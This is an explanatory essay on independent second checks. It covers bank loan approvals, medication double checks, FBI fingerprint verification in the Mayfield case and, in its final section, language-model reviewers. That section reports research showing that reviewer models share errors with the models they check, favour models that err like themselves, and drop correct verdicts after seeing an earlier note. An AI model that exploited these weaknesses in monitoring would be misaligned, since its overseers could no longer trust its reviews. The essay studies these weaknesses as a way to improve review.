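Defaults fell for everyone, perhaps because the economy improved. But they fell much further for customers rated 6 to 8, whose loans now needed a second approval. Customers rated 6 defaulted more often than those rated 5 before the new rule and less often after it. That reversal is hard to explain without the rule.

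Berg compared how defaults changed over time for loans that the new rule did and did not affect, and estimated that the second approval reduced the odds of default by almost 60 percent. Comparing customers just above and just below the rating threshold gave an estimated reduction of 66 percent.

Loan officers could bias the second comparison by adjusting an application until it no longer needed approval. When Berg allowed for this using records of what the officers first entered, the estimated reduction shrank from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points and became less certain. Its t-statistic in his slides for a 2014 conference was −1.73, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The comparison over time provides stronger evidence.

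### Rejected loans and better applications

Risk managers accepted about 80 percent of the applications they saw. Rejecting the other 20 percent could have halved the default rate. Suppose that 100 loans would have led to five defaults. If the risk managers reject 20 and the default rate among the other 80 is half as high, two defaults remain. The other three would have come from the 20 rejected borrowers, a default rate of 15 percent. That is plausible for a skilled reviewer, but the bank also turns away 17 people who would have repaid.

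Even so, the rejections probably made financial sense. A default rate of 15 percent over two years is about 7.5 percent a year, and the bank expected to recover roughly 69 percent of a risky loan after a default. The bank would therefore lose around 2.3 percent of the money lent each year, compared with a profit margin of about 1 percent.

Loan officers may also have prepared better applications because they knew that a risk manager would read them. Berg's slides compare the risk manager to the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. The church rarely rejected a candidate, but the prospect of an opponent kept up the quality of the proposals. The data cannot separate this effect from the effect of rejections. If officers did prepare better applications for this reason, a second reader can improve the first reader's work rather than make them careless.

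Berg thinks the two employees' different incentives explain the result. The second approval helped about as much with experienced loan officers as with inexperienced ones, which makes it less likely that the risk managers simply knew more. Each loan officer always dealt with the same risk manager. Fixed pairs in Schikora's game learned to profit together, but the bank's risk managers had nothing to gain from a bad loan.

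DeYoung (2014), in *Session on “Risk Management”*, fairly objected that the bank introduced the rule during a downturn, when defaults were high, and that it may be less useful when the economy is growing. DeYoung also pointed out that a lower default rate does not show what happened to the bank's earnings or growth. Asking why the bank did not simply change how it paid its loan officers, DeYoung suggested that paying them by volume makes them good at selling, so it may be efficient to let them sell and pay someone else to catch their mistakes.

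### When the first reader expects a correction

A second approval seems to work less well when the first employee knows things that the second can't check. Brown and colleagues studied 10,568 credit ratings of small businesses at six Swiss banks. A loan officer combined the client's accounts with personal judgements, for example about the quality of its management. The officer could also override the resulting rating, which ran from 1 (worst) to 8. In 77 percent of cases, a credit officer then had to approve the rating and could change it.

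Loan officers proposed more generous ratings when they knew someone would review them. About one client in five was rated one notch higher than it would have been without the review. Credit officers expected this and lowered some ratings, on average by about one notch for every eight clients. They mostly corrected overrides, which were easy to see, and hardly touched generous answers to the questions about management and outlook. Experienced loan officers had apparently noticed this, as they inflated the answers, while less experienced ones relied more on overrides.

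So the first reader was not independent of the second, despite deciding earlier. Blinding the credit officer to the proposed rating would hide the overrides, but the credit officer would still have to rely on the exaggerated answers.

The credit officers' corrections did not make the ratings more accurate. Brown and colleagues compared 3,889 ratings from two of the banks with defaults over the next 12 months. Among financially weak clients whose ratings needed no approval, 12.5 percent defaulted, but those whose rating a loan officer had raised by one notch were about four percentage points less likely to default. The loan officers evidently knew something that was not in the accounts. The credit officers' corrections had no clear relation to default.

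This is weaker evidence than Berg's. Only 161 clients defaulted, so a modest benefit from the corrections would be easy to miss. A correction may also have led the bank to demand more collateral or lend less, which could have prevented the default that would have proved the credit officer right. The banks also did not choose at random which ratings needed approval. At the one bank with a good mix of ratings that did and did not need approval, the inflation was smaller, and chance could explain it once the researchers accounted for the loan officers' experience.

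Another study of small-business lending, *The Effect of Delegation of Decision Rights and Control* (2019), reached a similar conclusion at a single bank. Loans that needed higher-level approval had larger discounts on the standard interest rate, and the bank was more likely to downgrade them in the following period. The researchers suspect that loan officers described these clients too favourably. But the bank sent its larger and riskier loans for higher-level approval, and in Berg's data that kind of selection made a useful control look harmful.

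The type of loan probably explains much of the difference between these studies. A risk manager who reviews a mortgage can check the applicant's income and the house's valuation against documents, but a credit officer who reviews a small business loan depends much more on what the loan officer chooses to write about the business's managers. Brown and colleagues doubt that a second approval is a good substitute for paying loan officers according to how well their loans perform. They cite an experiment by Cole and colleagues in which paying loan officers this way led them to screen borrowers more carefully and reduced credit risk.

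## Double checks of medicines and fingerprints

Hospitals and fingerprint laboratories often require a second check, but staff seldom carry it out independently. At an Australian children's hospital, nurses double-checked more than nine in ten of the doses that required it, but they checked only one dose in a hundred independently. FBI examiners who verified a fingerprint identification in 2004 knew their colleague's conclusion. It is less clear whether the first person becomes careless when another check will follow, because researchers have hardly tested this directly.

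A second check can fail in three ways. People may skip it, the second checker may copy the first answer, or both checkers may judge honestly from the same misleading evidence. Extra staff can help prevent skipped checks, and hiding the first answer can help prevent copying. If both checkers have the same misleading evidence, they need another source of information.

### Independent and primed checks

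Suppose a doctor prescribes 15 mg of a drug per kilogram for a child who weighs 12 kg. The dose is 180 mg, and if the syrup contains 24 mg per millilitre, the nurse draws up 7.5 ml. In an independent double check, a second nurse reads the prescription, the child's weight and the label, works out the volume without knowing the first nurse's answer, and then compares the two. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second the answer and asks them to confirm it.

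If the first nurse misreads the weight as 21 kg, the dose becomes 315 mg, or 13.1 ml. A second nurse who hears "315 milligrams, so 13.1 millilitres" can check the division, find it correct and approve an overdose. A nurse who starts from the chart will probably get the correct dose of 7.5 ml. But if someone wrote the wrong weight in the chart, two independent calculations will agree on the wrong dose.

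### How nurses check in practice

In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses on nine wards. Hospital rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did 36 independent checks (1.0 percent) and 3,296 primed ones (92.5 percent), and skipped or did not finish the other 231 (6.5 percent). An audit of signatures would have found high compliance because it would have counted primed checks along with independent ones.

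Nurses can also complete most of a check but skip a crucial step. A systematic review by Koyama and colleagues (2020) includes a British study in which researchers observed 2,000 doses at a children's hospital. Nurses double-checked 11 of the 15 steps at least 90 percent of the time, but the dose calculation only 30 percent of the time. Nurses skip checks mostly for practical reasons. *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse, along with a belief that the check is unnecessary.

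Simulations have found similar results. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors prepared an opioid in a room with planted errors. They typically performed only one of the seven items in the double check, and just under half checked the dose.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* describes 29 errors in ordering or preparing a drug that staff could have caught at the double check but did not. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step containing the error together and missed it. In the other 15, the check apparently did not cover that step. A rule requiring nurses to check every step would therefore not have fixed the first 14 failures. Emergencies are a hard test of double checks, though, and checks on ordinary wards may work better.

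### Do double checks prevent medication errors?

On the Australian wards, a reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose compared the observers' notes with the medical records. For doses that required a double check, the odds of an error when nurses did one were 0.89 times the odds when they did not (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). This is weak evidence of any benefit, though the interval includes a useful reduction in errors. Because nearly all the checks were primed, the result can't show how well independent checks work.

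Nurses also chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the rules did not require it. Errors were less likely with these voluntary checks (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95) and potentially less serious. Perhaps a nurse who asks for help already has a doubt, which gives both nurses something to look for. Careful nurses may also ask more often, and an observational study can't easily separate these two explanations.

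Koyama and colleagues found 13 studies of double-checking and rated three of them as good. None measured harm to patients. The table shows the most informative comparisons from their review.

| Study | Type of evidence | Result with double checks | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geriatric wards, Australia, 1992 | Randomised trial, 129,234 doses | 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses, compared with 2.98 | Charts and incident reports miss many errors |
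| Insulin injections, US, 2016 | Randomised trial, 5,238 doses | Odds of an error 0.85 times as high (0.59 to 1.21) | Nurses reported their own errors, but only in the double-check group |
| Simulated patient, US, 2018 | Randomised experiment, 43 pairs of nurses | 33% caught a wrong dose, compared with 9% | The two groups gave different drugs |
| Adult wards, Finland, 2015 | Observation, 1,058 doses | Odds of an error 0.44 times as high (0.27 to 0.72) | Double-checked doses may have differed in other ways |

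The simulation comes closest to testing independence. Nurses who checked independently caught both planted errors, a wrong dose and a wrong drug, more often than those who did primed checks. But the researchers randomised the nurses to single or double checking, not to independent or primed checks, so better nurses may have chosen to check independently. The researchers also saw junior nurses fail to correct senior ones.

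All four results favour double checks, though chance could explain those for insulin and the simulated wrong dose. Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient, which seems fair. A later review, *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, cites them as showing that double-checking is not effective, a stronger conclusion than these studies support. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* defends judicious use of independent checks.

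Selective use makes sense because double checks take so much time. Each one on the Australian wards took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. If double checks prevented 0.86 errors per 1,000 doses, as in the 1992 trial, preventing one error would take about 124 hours. That estimate is probably too high, since Koyama and colleagues cite error rates of 20 to 25 percent of doses, and the 1992 records must have missed most errors.

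Surveys can't settle which drugs need a second check. In *Medical error in neonatal units*, Italian units that double-checked preparation only for high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors as units that double-checked every drug. Units with no double check had 1.65 times the odds, a difference that could be due to chance. Selective checking probably looks worse than no checking because some units introduced it after noticing errors, or were better at recording them.

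### Does the first person take less care?

A nurse who knows that a colleague will check the dose may take less care, and so may the colleague. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* lists this diffusion of responsibility among the objections to double-checking. Koyama and colleagues cite support for it from qualitative studies, which can show that the worry is plausible but not how large the effect is.

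The first nurse would have to become quite careless to cancel the benefit of a good second check. Suppose a nurse working alone makes 12 errors in 1,000 doses. A second nurse who catches a third of them leaves eight. The benefit disappears only if the first nurse starts making 18 errors, half as many again. In general, if the second person catches a share *d* of the errors, the check stops helping when the first person's errors rise by

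*d* / (1 − *d*).

A primed check that catches only a tenth of errors is much more fragile, because an 11 percent rise is enough to cancel it.

Trials that compare single with double checking measure the net effect, including any loss of care when nurses know someone else will check. In the 1992 trial, fewer recorded errors remained with two nurses, so if the records are reliable, the second check removed more errors than any carelessness added. The near-zero result on the Australian wards could mean either that the second nurses caught very few errors, or that they caught a fair number that the first nurses would not have made alone.

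To find out, researchers would need a comparison with people who know that nobody will check their work. That comparison is also missing in breast screening, and the bank studies don't provide it. Some loan officers inflated their ratings when they expected a review, while others may have prepared better applications.

### How a second examiner verifies a fingerprint

A latent print is the mark a finger leaves at a crime scene, often faint, smudged or incomplete. An examiner analyses it, compares it with a known person's print, and decides that the two came from the same finger (identification) or different fingers (exclusion), or that the comparison is inconclusive. A second examiner then verifies the decision.

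*A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, describes how the FBI laboratory verified fingerprint conclusions in 2004. The laboratory verified only identifications, so every verifier knew the first verdict. Examiners could choose their own verifier and consult them. If a verifier declined to confirm an identification, a supervisor could pick another verifier without recording the refusal.

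### The Brandon Mayfield case

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and asked for help identifying it. The FBI searched a database covering more than 47 million people and got 20 candidates. One was Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

According to the official inquiry by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, published in 2006, the FBI identified Mayfield as the source of the print on March 19. An examiner, Green, had made the identification, and John Massey, a retired examiner working on contract, had verified it. Massey knew Green's verdict, but he did not depend on Green for work or promotion, and he waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding. The unit chief, Michael Wieners, also agreed, without doing a full examination. He later said that his high regard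 for Green and Massey had biased him.

On April 13, the FBI learned that the Spanish laboratory had reached a negative result. FBI laboratory staff told colleagues that they were "absolutely confident" without first finding out why the Spanish disagreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield on May 6. On May 19, a court-appointed expert, Kenneth Moses, also attributed the print to Mayfield. The same day, Spanish police told the FBI that it belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. The court released Mayfield to home detention on May 20, and the FBI withdrew its identification on May 24.

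Several members of an international panel that the FBI convened thought that knowledge of Green's conclusion had "tainted" the later examinations. If they were right, this was a case of what radiologists call alliterative error. The Office of the Inspector General found too little evidence to blame the verification procedure. Massey had declined an interview and left no notes, and Moses, who was outside the FBI and under no pressure to agree with colleagues there, had reached the same conclusion.

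Moses was free of office pressure, but he knew what the FBI had concluded, which weakens his agreement as evidence. He later described the point at which "my mind shifted toward agreement with the Bureau's identification". A blinded examiner might have been more cautious.

The prints were also unusually similar. Up to ten small ridge details in the Madrid print corresponded roughly to details in both men's fingers, whereas earlier reports had described no more than eight or nine such details shared by different people. A computer search through millions of people's prints makes such a coincidence much more likely, because the software looks for the closest resemblance. Ken Smith, a member of the international panel, had come across 25 to 30 wrong identifications in 14 years on a certification board, and all but one involved a computer search.

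A blinded verifier would have seen the same ten details and might well have made the same mistake. A blinded checker would probably also have repeated the mistake in Citibank's Revlon payment. Comparing the print with Daoud's fingerprints finally exposed the error.

Mayfield's print also changed how Green read the Madrid one. Green had marked seven details before the search, and after seeing Mayfield's print he changed the type or position of five. Four of those five had been right the first time. He eventually charted 15 matching details, five of which had no counterpart in Daoud's prints. A verifier who didn't know Green's verdict could still be influenced in the same way, because the verifier also has to look at Mayfield's print. The FBI now requires examiners to finish and record their analysis of a latent print before they see any known print, so any later change is visible in the record.

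### What a blinded second examiner would catch

In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) tested 169 examiners on about 100 pairs of prints each, drawn from 744 pairs whose true sources the researchers knew. In 4,083 comparisons of prints from different fingers, examiners made six wrong identifications, a rate of 0.1 percent. No two examiners made the same error, so a blinded second examiner would probably have caught all six.

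Wrong exclusions were far more common. Examiners excluded 7.5 percent of the pairs that came from the same finger, and 85 percent of examiners made this error at least once. A blinded colleague would have caught most of these errors, but on some pairs many examiners made the same one. In one pair with a badly distorted known print, 15 of 18 examiners wrongly excluded the true source. If one of those 15 had judged the pair first, a randomly chosen colleague from the other 17 would have repeated the mistake 82 percent of the time. In practice, a colleague might never have seen the pair, because professional guidelines required verification only for identifications. Similarly, when only the mammograms that a first reader wants to recall are read twice, nobody checks for cancers the first reader missed in the rest.

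These catch rates are calculations, since the examiners all worked alone and nobody verified their conclusions. The examiners also knew they were taking a test. The researchers chose difficult lookalikes from searches of the FBI database, but 224 non-matching pairs are too few to show how often a resemblance as close as Mayfield's would mislead two examiners.

Some disagreement between examiners is normal. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated only 89 percent of their own identifications and 90 percent of their exclusions.

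Pacheco, Cerchiai and Stoiloff (2014) had examiners verify each other's decisions in *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*. The 109 participants made 42 wrong identifications. The researchers sent 17 of these to other examiners, who could see the earlier verdict, and none of them confirmed the mistake. Many of the 42 errors seemed to be clerical, however, and clerical errors are easier to catch than those caused by prints that look alike. When examiners unknowingly received their own wrong identifications again, they repeated about 31 percent. A second examiner seems to catch more errors than the same examiner looking again, although the numbers are small.

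Another group saw two earlier verdicts, an identification and a colleague's verification. This group confirmed 73.0 percent of the correct identifications, compared with 94.2 percent in the group that saw one verdict, and rejected 96.5 percent of the wrong ones. If people simply followed the majority, it should have confirmed more identifications than the group that saw one verdict. The groups judged different prints, so harder prints may explain the gap. Since neither group was blinded, the experiment can't show what blinding would add.

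The Miami-Dade test allows a rough comparison with the FBI before the Mayfield error. Wieners told the Office of the Inspector General that he had never had to resolve a dispute between an examiner and a verifier since becoming unit chief in 2001, though his unit had made thousands of identifications. In the Miami-Dade test, examiners who saw one earlier verdict declined to confirm about 6 percent of correct identifications. At that rate, the FBI unit would have had nearly 60 refusals per 1,000. The test prints may have been harder than ordinary casework, and the FBI did not record every refusal. The investigators also thought first examiners might have been more cautious because they knew someone would check their work. Even so, the fact that no dispute reached Wieners suggests that many verifiers deferred to their colleagues or that staff settled disagreements without a record.

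### Which fingerprints the FBI verifies blind

The FBI still uses ordinary verification for most identifications. A supervisor now chooses the verifier, who knows the first verdict but has to examine unmarked photographs and document a separate conclusion.

By 2011, the laboratory had added blind verification for the cases it considered riskiest. These are mainly cases in which an examiner reaches a conclusion about only one latent print, so no other print from the scene can support or contradict it. Such an identification gets both an ordinary and a blind verification. The laboratory also blind-verifies any identification that examiners agreed on only after a dispute.

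A verifier who receives only identifications can guess the first verdict, so the FBI also includes single exclusions and inconclusive results in blind verification. The supervisor picks a verifier from a different team, who must not have overheard discussion of the case, and withholds the computer's search screen. Examiners told the Office of the Inspector General that they could not guess the first verdict. The laboratory had also tried preparing decoy cases but found them too time-consuming.

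The FBI used blind verification to re-examine 174 older identifications that, like Mayfield's, rested on a single print and a database search. The second examiners confirmed all of them. A sample of that size still can't rule out that blinded examiners would reject up to about 2 percent of such identifications. Two examiners can also be misled by the same resemblance. It is unclear how many other laboratories verify blind, or whether they choose the same kinds of cases.

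## Do language-model reviewers work as independent second readers?

Language models that review other models' work are only partly independent of them. Different models often make the same mistakes, and a reviewer that can see an earlier verdict often adopts it. Human second readers have both problems too. It is much easier to hide the first verdict from a model than from a person, but two copies of one model have far more in common than two radiologists do.

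### What a reviewer model does

In a team of AI agents, one model writes code, answers a question or carries out a task, and a reviewer model checks the result. The reviewer may return a verdict, a score, a list of faults or a corrected version. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) describes a system in which one model saves its work, then a model from another company reads it and grades each fault as blocking or advisory. A blocking fault normally sends the work back to the first model, which by default gets three rounds to fix it.

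When a model hands in code, it in effect gives a verdict that the code is correct, so it is somewhat like a first reader, although it also wrote the code. Teams may also use two reviewers, which is closer to double reading. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) groups reviewers by their relation to the author, separating models that check their own answers from those that check a model of the same family (such as a smaller version) or a different family.

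A model's only information about a particular case is in its context, which is the text it receives with the request and anything it looks up while working. The system's designer blinds a reviewer by leaving the first verdict out of that text, but verdicts can easily get in by accident. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, point out that an earlier score may stay in the context as a tag on a revised draft or as a label from an earlier stage.

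A second reviewer model, like a second radiologist, adds less when it tends to miss what the first one missed. Two models that each catch 70 percent of bugs will together catch 91 percent if their misses are independent, but only about 80 percent if their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. On another, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected from random choice.

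This measure ignores how often both models are wrong, so it differs from error correlation. It matters for review because a reviewer that arrives at the author's wrong answer will approve it. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models for this reason, and often overrated models from their own company most. The judges also marked down correct answers to questions they would have got wrong.

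The similarity was greater between models from the same company, but also between models that were both accurate, whoever had made them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. Their measure, CAPA, works like Cohen's kappa. It takes the agreement between two models, subtracts the agreement expected from two unrelated models of the same accuracy, and divides by the most that could remain:

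CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

The correction is necessary because two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time are both right on 81 percent of questions. After the correction, the more capable models still made more similar errors than the less capable ones, although Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers.

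Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes were similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51 percent right and the smaller Qwen model got 41 percent. So choosing a judge that did not write the answers does not remove the bias.

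Newer studies measure error correlation directly. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check labels for online shopping. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 15 models on two sets of questions with known answers.

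| Study | Average error correlation | Same family | Different families |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kohli, sentence pairs | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE*, shopping labels | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

A model from another family is therefore a slightly better second reader than one from the same family, but it is not independent. In Kohli's data, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and the similarity between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.60.

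These correlations are no higher than the 0.54 estimated for two Dutch radiologists. But the radiologists' figure covers only women with cancer, and a mixture of obvious and faint cases pushes any correlation up, so the numbers don't show that models are the more independent readers. A fair comparison needs people and models to judge the same cases. Kohli had 100 human answers for each pair of sentences and used a formula that converts correlated votes into an equivalent number of independent ones. For *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ, it is

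*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ].

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models at the same correlation would not raise that above 2.6. Ten people were equivalent to between four and six votes, depending on the question set. The comparison favours people somewhat, because Kohli took the majority human answer as the truth. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a larger gap in forecasting, where the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters in earlier research.

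Difficult cases can explain why radiologists miss the same tumours, but difficulty explains less of the overlap between language models' errors. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among sentence pairs that people found about equally hard, the average correlation between the models' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06. The models may share difficulties that people don't have, perhaps because they learned from similar text. Asking them to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

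### Does it help if another company made the reviewer?

The studies above mostly use questions with a short list of possible answers. A code reviewer has to notice a fault that nobody has pointed out, which is more like reading a mammogram.

For *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 outputs (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. When the same model reviewed them in a new session, it found 56 of the errors. A second new session raised the total to 64. Using GPT-5.4 as the second reviewer instead raised it from 56 to 85.

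So the other company's model found 29 more errors, and the copy found eight more. If the two companies' models had missed errors independently, they would have found about 96 together, and the counts imply a correlation of about 0.31 between their misses. The larger gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing companies, since it found 64 errors in a single reading. On the 29 pieces where Song could compare them, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that chance could explain.

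The scoring may also have been unfair to Claude, because Song's software matched the reviews to Korean descriptions of the errors, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms, Claude did slightly better than GPT-5.4 on its own code, but GPT-5.4 did much better on the tutorials.

Dong's results show how much depends on a reviewer's threshold for objecting. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short programs, and Dong counted a program as defective if it passed the tests the model could see but failed a hidden set. An OpenAI model read each program eight times and blocked 30 percent of the defective ones and 16 percent of the correct ones. A stronger model from Anthropic, which also makes Haiku, blocked about 4 percent of the defective programs and 3 percent of the correct ones. When advisory findings were counted too, the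 Anthropic model flagged 59 percent of the defective programs and the OpenAI model 35 percent. The Anthropic model had found many of the faults but rated them too minor to block the program. It also flagged more of the correct programs, 34 percent compared with 19 percent for the OpenAI model.

In a separate test on scientific code, Haiku reviewed its own programs. Over eight readings, it flagged about 26 percent of the defective programs and 18 percent of the correct ones, so its objections were a weak guide to which programs were wrong. The OpenAI model flagged 73 percent of the defective programs and 36 percent of the correct ones. These results are consistent with a model being unable to detect its own mistakes, but Haiku is also a small model and may be poor at reviewing anyone's code.

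Some bugs are probably impossible for any reviewer to detect. The first three groups of models that Dong tested all missed the same 57 of the 110 defective short programs. For 44 of those, two models later agreed that the written instructions did not settle what the program should have done. A bug that no reviewer could have found raises the correlation between reviewers' errors even though nobody overlooked anything, as does an interval cancer that left no sign on the earlier mammogram.

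### What happens when the reviewer sees a verdict

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested reviewers that could gather their own evidence. Four models could run code and inspect files to judge whether an AI agent had completed tasks such as moving a database or repairing software. Each model first judged every task three times without seeing another reviewer's verdict, and the majority counted as its own view. The researchers then told the model in a note that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion, and the model judged the task three more times.

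As in the trial with skin pathologists, the earlier verdict always contradicted the reader's own. In the worst combination of model and task, the model changed 40 percent of its correct verdicts after seeing the note. Across all five sets of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed 18 percent of its correct verdicts and corrected 30 percent of its wrong ones. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, because models don't always give the same answer twice. Using the majority of three judgements reduces this problem but does not remove it.

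The note was more persuasive when it said that the agent had failed. In four of the five sets of tasks, the models changed more correct passes to failures than correct failures to passes. The exception was a set of software repairs, where they more often let faulty work through. English mammogram readers showed a pattern similar to the main result, copying recalls but apparently not passes.

In a related test with Sonnet, an expert's opinion had the largest effect and an earlier model's had the smallest, though it was still substantial. The 18 percent may therefore overstate the effect of showing one model another's verdict. But even when the note said that its writer had "only skimmed this" and thought the agent might have failed, it overturned about one in ten correct verdicts.

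The two Claude models mostly looked at the evidence before adopting the note's verdict, whereas a person who copies a colleague may have stopped looking too soon. In 67 percent of Sonnet's harmful changes and 75 percent of Opus 4.7's, the model found the right evidence, wrote down the correct conclusion and then gave the note's verdict instead. Telling such a model to investigate more thoroughly would probably not help. These models changed more correct verdicts on tasks where they took more steps, although harder tasks may explain both the extra steps and the changes.

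Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models mark 20 fixed texts out of five, with or without a line saying that an earlier attempt had received a certain score. They chose that score at random, always below the pass mark of four. Seven of the eight models gave lower marks when the line was included. Claude Sonnet 4.5's marks fell by 0.7 points on average and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points, but two of the Llama models hardly changed. How far the earlier score fell below the pass mark seemed to matter little in the cases the researchers examined closely.

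Their second experiment used labels that a company's software had given to marketing messages. Where the original label was wrong, GPT-4.1 corrected it 21.6 percent of the time when it could not see the label and 11.3 percent when it could. Where the original label was right, the researchers replaced it with a wrong one, and accuracy fell from 76.3 to 68.5 percent. Every label they showed was wrong, so the experiment measures only the harm from bad verdicts, not the benefit of good ones.

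Earlier verdicts seem to have less influence where a model can check the answer. Marks fell by an average of only 0.05 points for code reviews, compared with about 0.3 for summaries, stories and factual answers. Brown and colleagues likewise saw fewer changes on software repairs with tests that the judge could run than on file-sorting tasks. The plausibility of the earlier answer also matters. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the models it tested conformed to a group, but hardly ever to an answer far from their own. Ten other participants were often no more persuasive than five. In Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments with people, when a group unanimously gave a wrong answer, participants repeated it about 32 percent of the time, according to *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026).

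### When hiding the verdict pays

Sonnet accepted correct notes more readily than wrong ones, so showing it an earlier verdict can sometimes help. As with pathologists, the effect depends on which reader is usually right when the two disagree. Suppose that Sonnet, working alone, would disagree with a first reader about 100 tasks, and that it responds to real verdicts as it did to the notes. The next table shows how many more or fewer of the 100 it would get right if it saw the first verdict. It includes two of the protections that Brown and colleagues tried: a one-line warning not to trust earlier reviews, and a checklist that made the model cite evidence for each requirement.

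| First verdict shown | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Change if Sonnet would be right on 50 | Change if Sonnet would be right on 80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With no protection | 18% | 30% | +6.0 | −8.4 |
| With a warning | 5% | 12% | +3.5 | −1.6 |
| With a checklist | 16% | 19% | +1.5 | −9.0 |

Showing the second reader the first verdict helps when the two readers are equally good, since each is then right in half of their disagreements. It starts to do harm when the second reader would be right in more than about 62 of 100 disagreements, as when a strong model reviews a weak one's verdicts.

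The warning makes Sonnet ignore good and bad verdicts alike, so it works like partial blinding. A similar warning was less dependable with GPT-4.1, where it removed the average loss of accuracy on the marketing messages but did not help with the scores on the one text where Kapetanovic and colleagues tested it. Leaving out the verdict is simpler and works for every model.

Brown and colleagues would rather teach models to weigh an earlier verdict against the evidence than hide it. About a third of the helpful changes came from a check that the model had skipped the first time, and blinding would prevent those changes. But a system can still get them by recording a blinded verdict first and asking the model to look again if the two verdicts disagree. Seeing the first verdict early also makes the readers' agreement weaker evidence that they are right, a drawback not shown in the table.

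### Voting, discussion and a final decision

In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) measured that loss on medical exam questions. Three copies of a model, each playing a different specialist, answered separately. Another model call summarised their analyses in a short report. The three copies read it and voted again, and a last call chose the final answer. The researchers recorded the votes before and after the report.

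Disagreement was a useful warning before the report. The votes were more divided on a randomly chosen wrong final answer than on a randomly chosen right one 62 to 69 percent of the time, counting ties as half. After the report, this fell to 54 to 57 percent, where 50 percent is chance. When the final vote on the American questions was unanimous, the answer was right 81 to 94 percent of the time if the vote before the report had also been unanimous, but only 58 to 63 percent of the time if it had been split two to one. Disagreement also became less informative among unblinded pathologists, but the loss was much smaller.

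When one of the three had the only correct answer, it switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59 to 72 percent of cases. A simulation suggested that agreement lost its value because dissenters joined the majority about as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

The discussion did not make up for this with better answers. On the American questions, taking the most common of five separate answers was more accurate than the consultation for two of the three models, by 3.1 and 4.4 percentage points, and used five calls instead of nine. For the third model, and for all three on Vietnamese questions, chance could explain the difference. According to *Minority Sentinel* (2026), *Debate or Vote* (2025) similarly found no significant difference in accuracy between debating and answering separately when the answers were combined in the same way.

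A lone model with the correct answer may fare better when the task is a logic puzzle. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that models in a minority kept a correct answer more readily than they gave up a wrong one. An argument about a puzzle is easier to check step by step than one about a diagnosis. Even on puzzles, though, the study found that a wrong majority discouraged models from correcting themselves.

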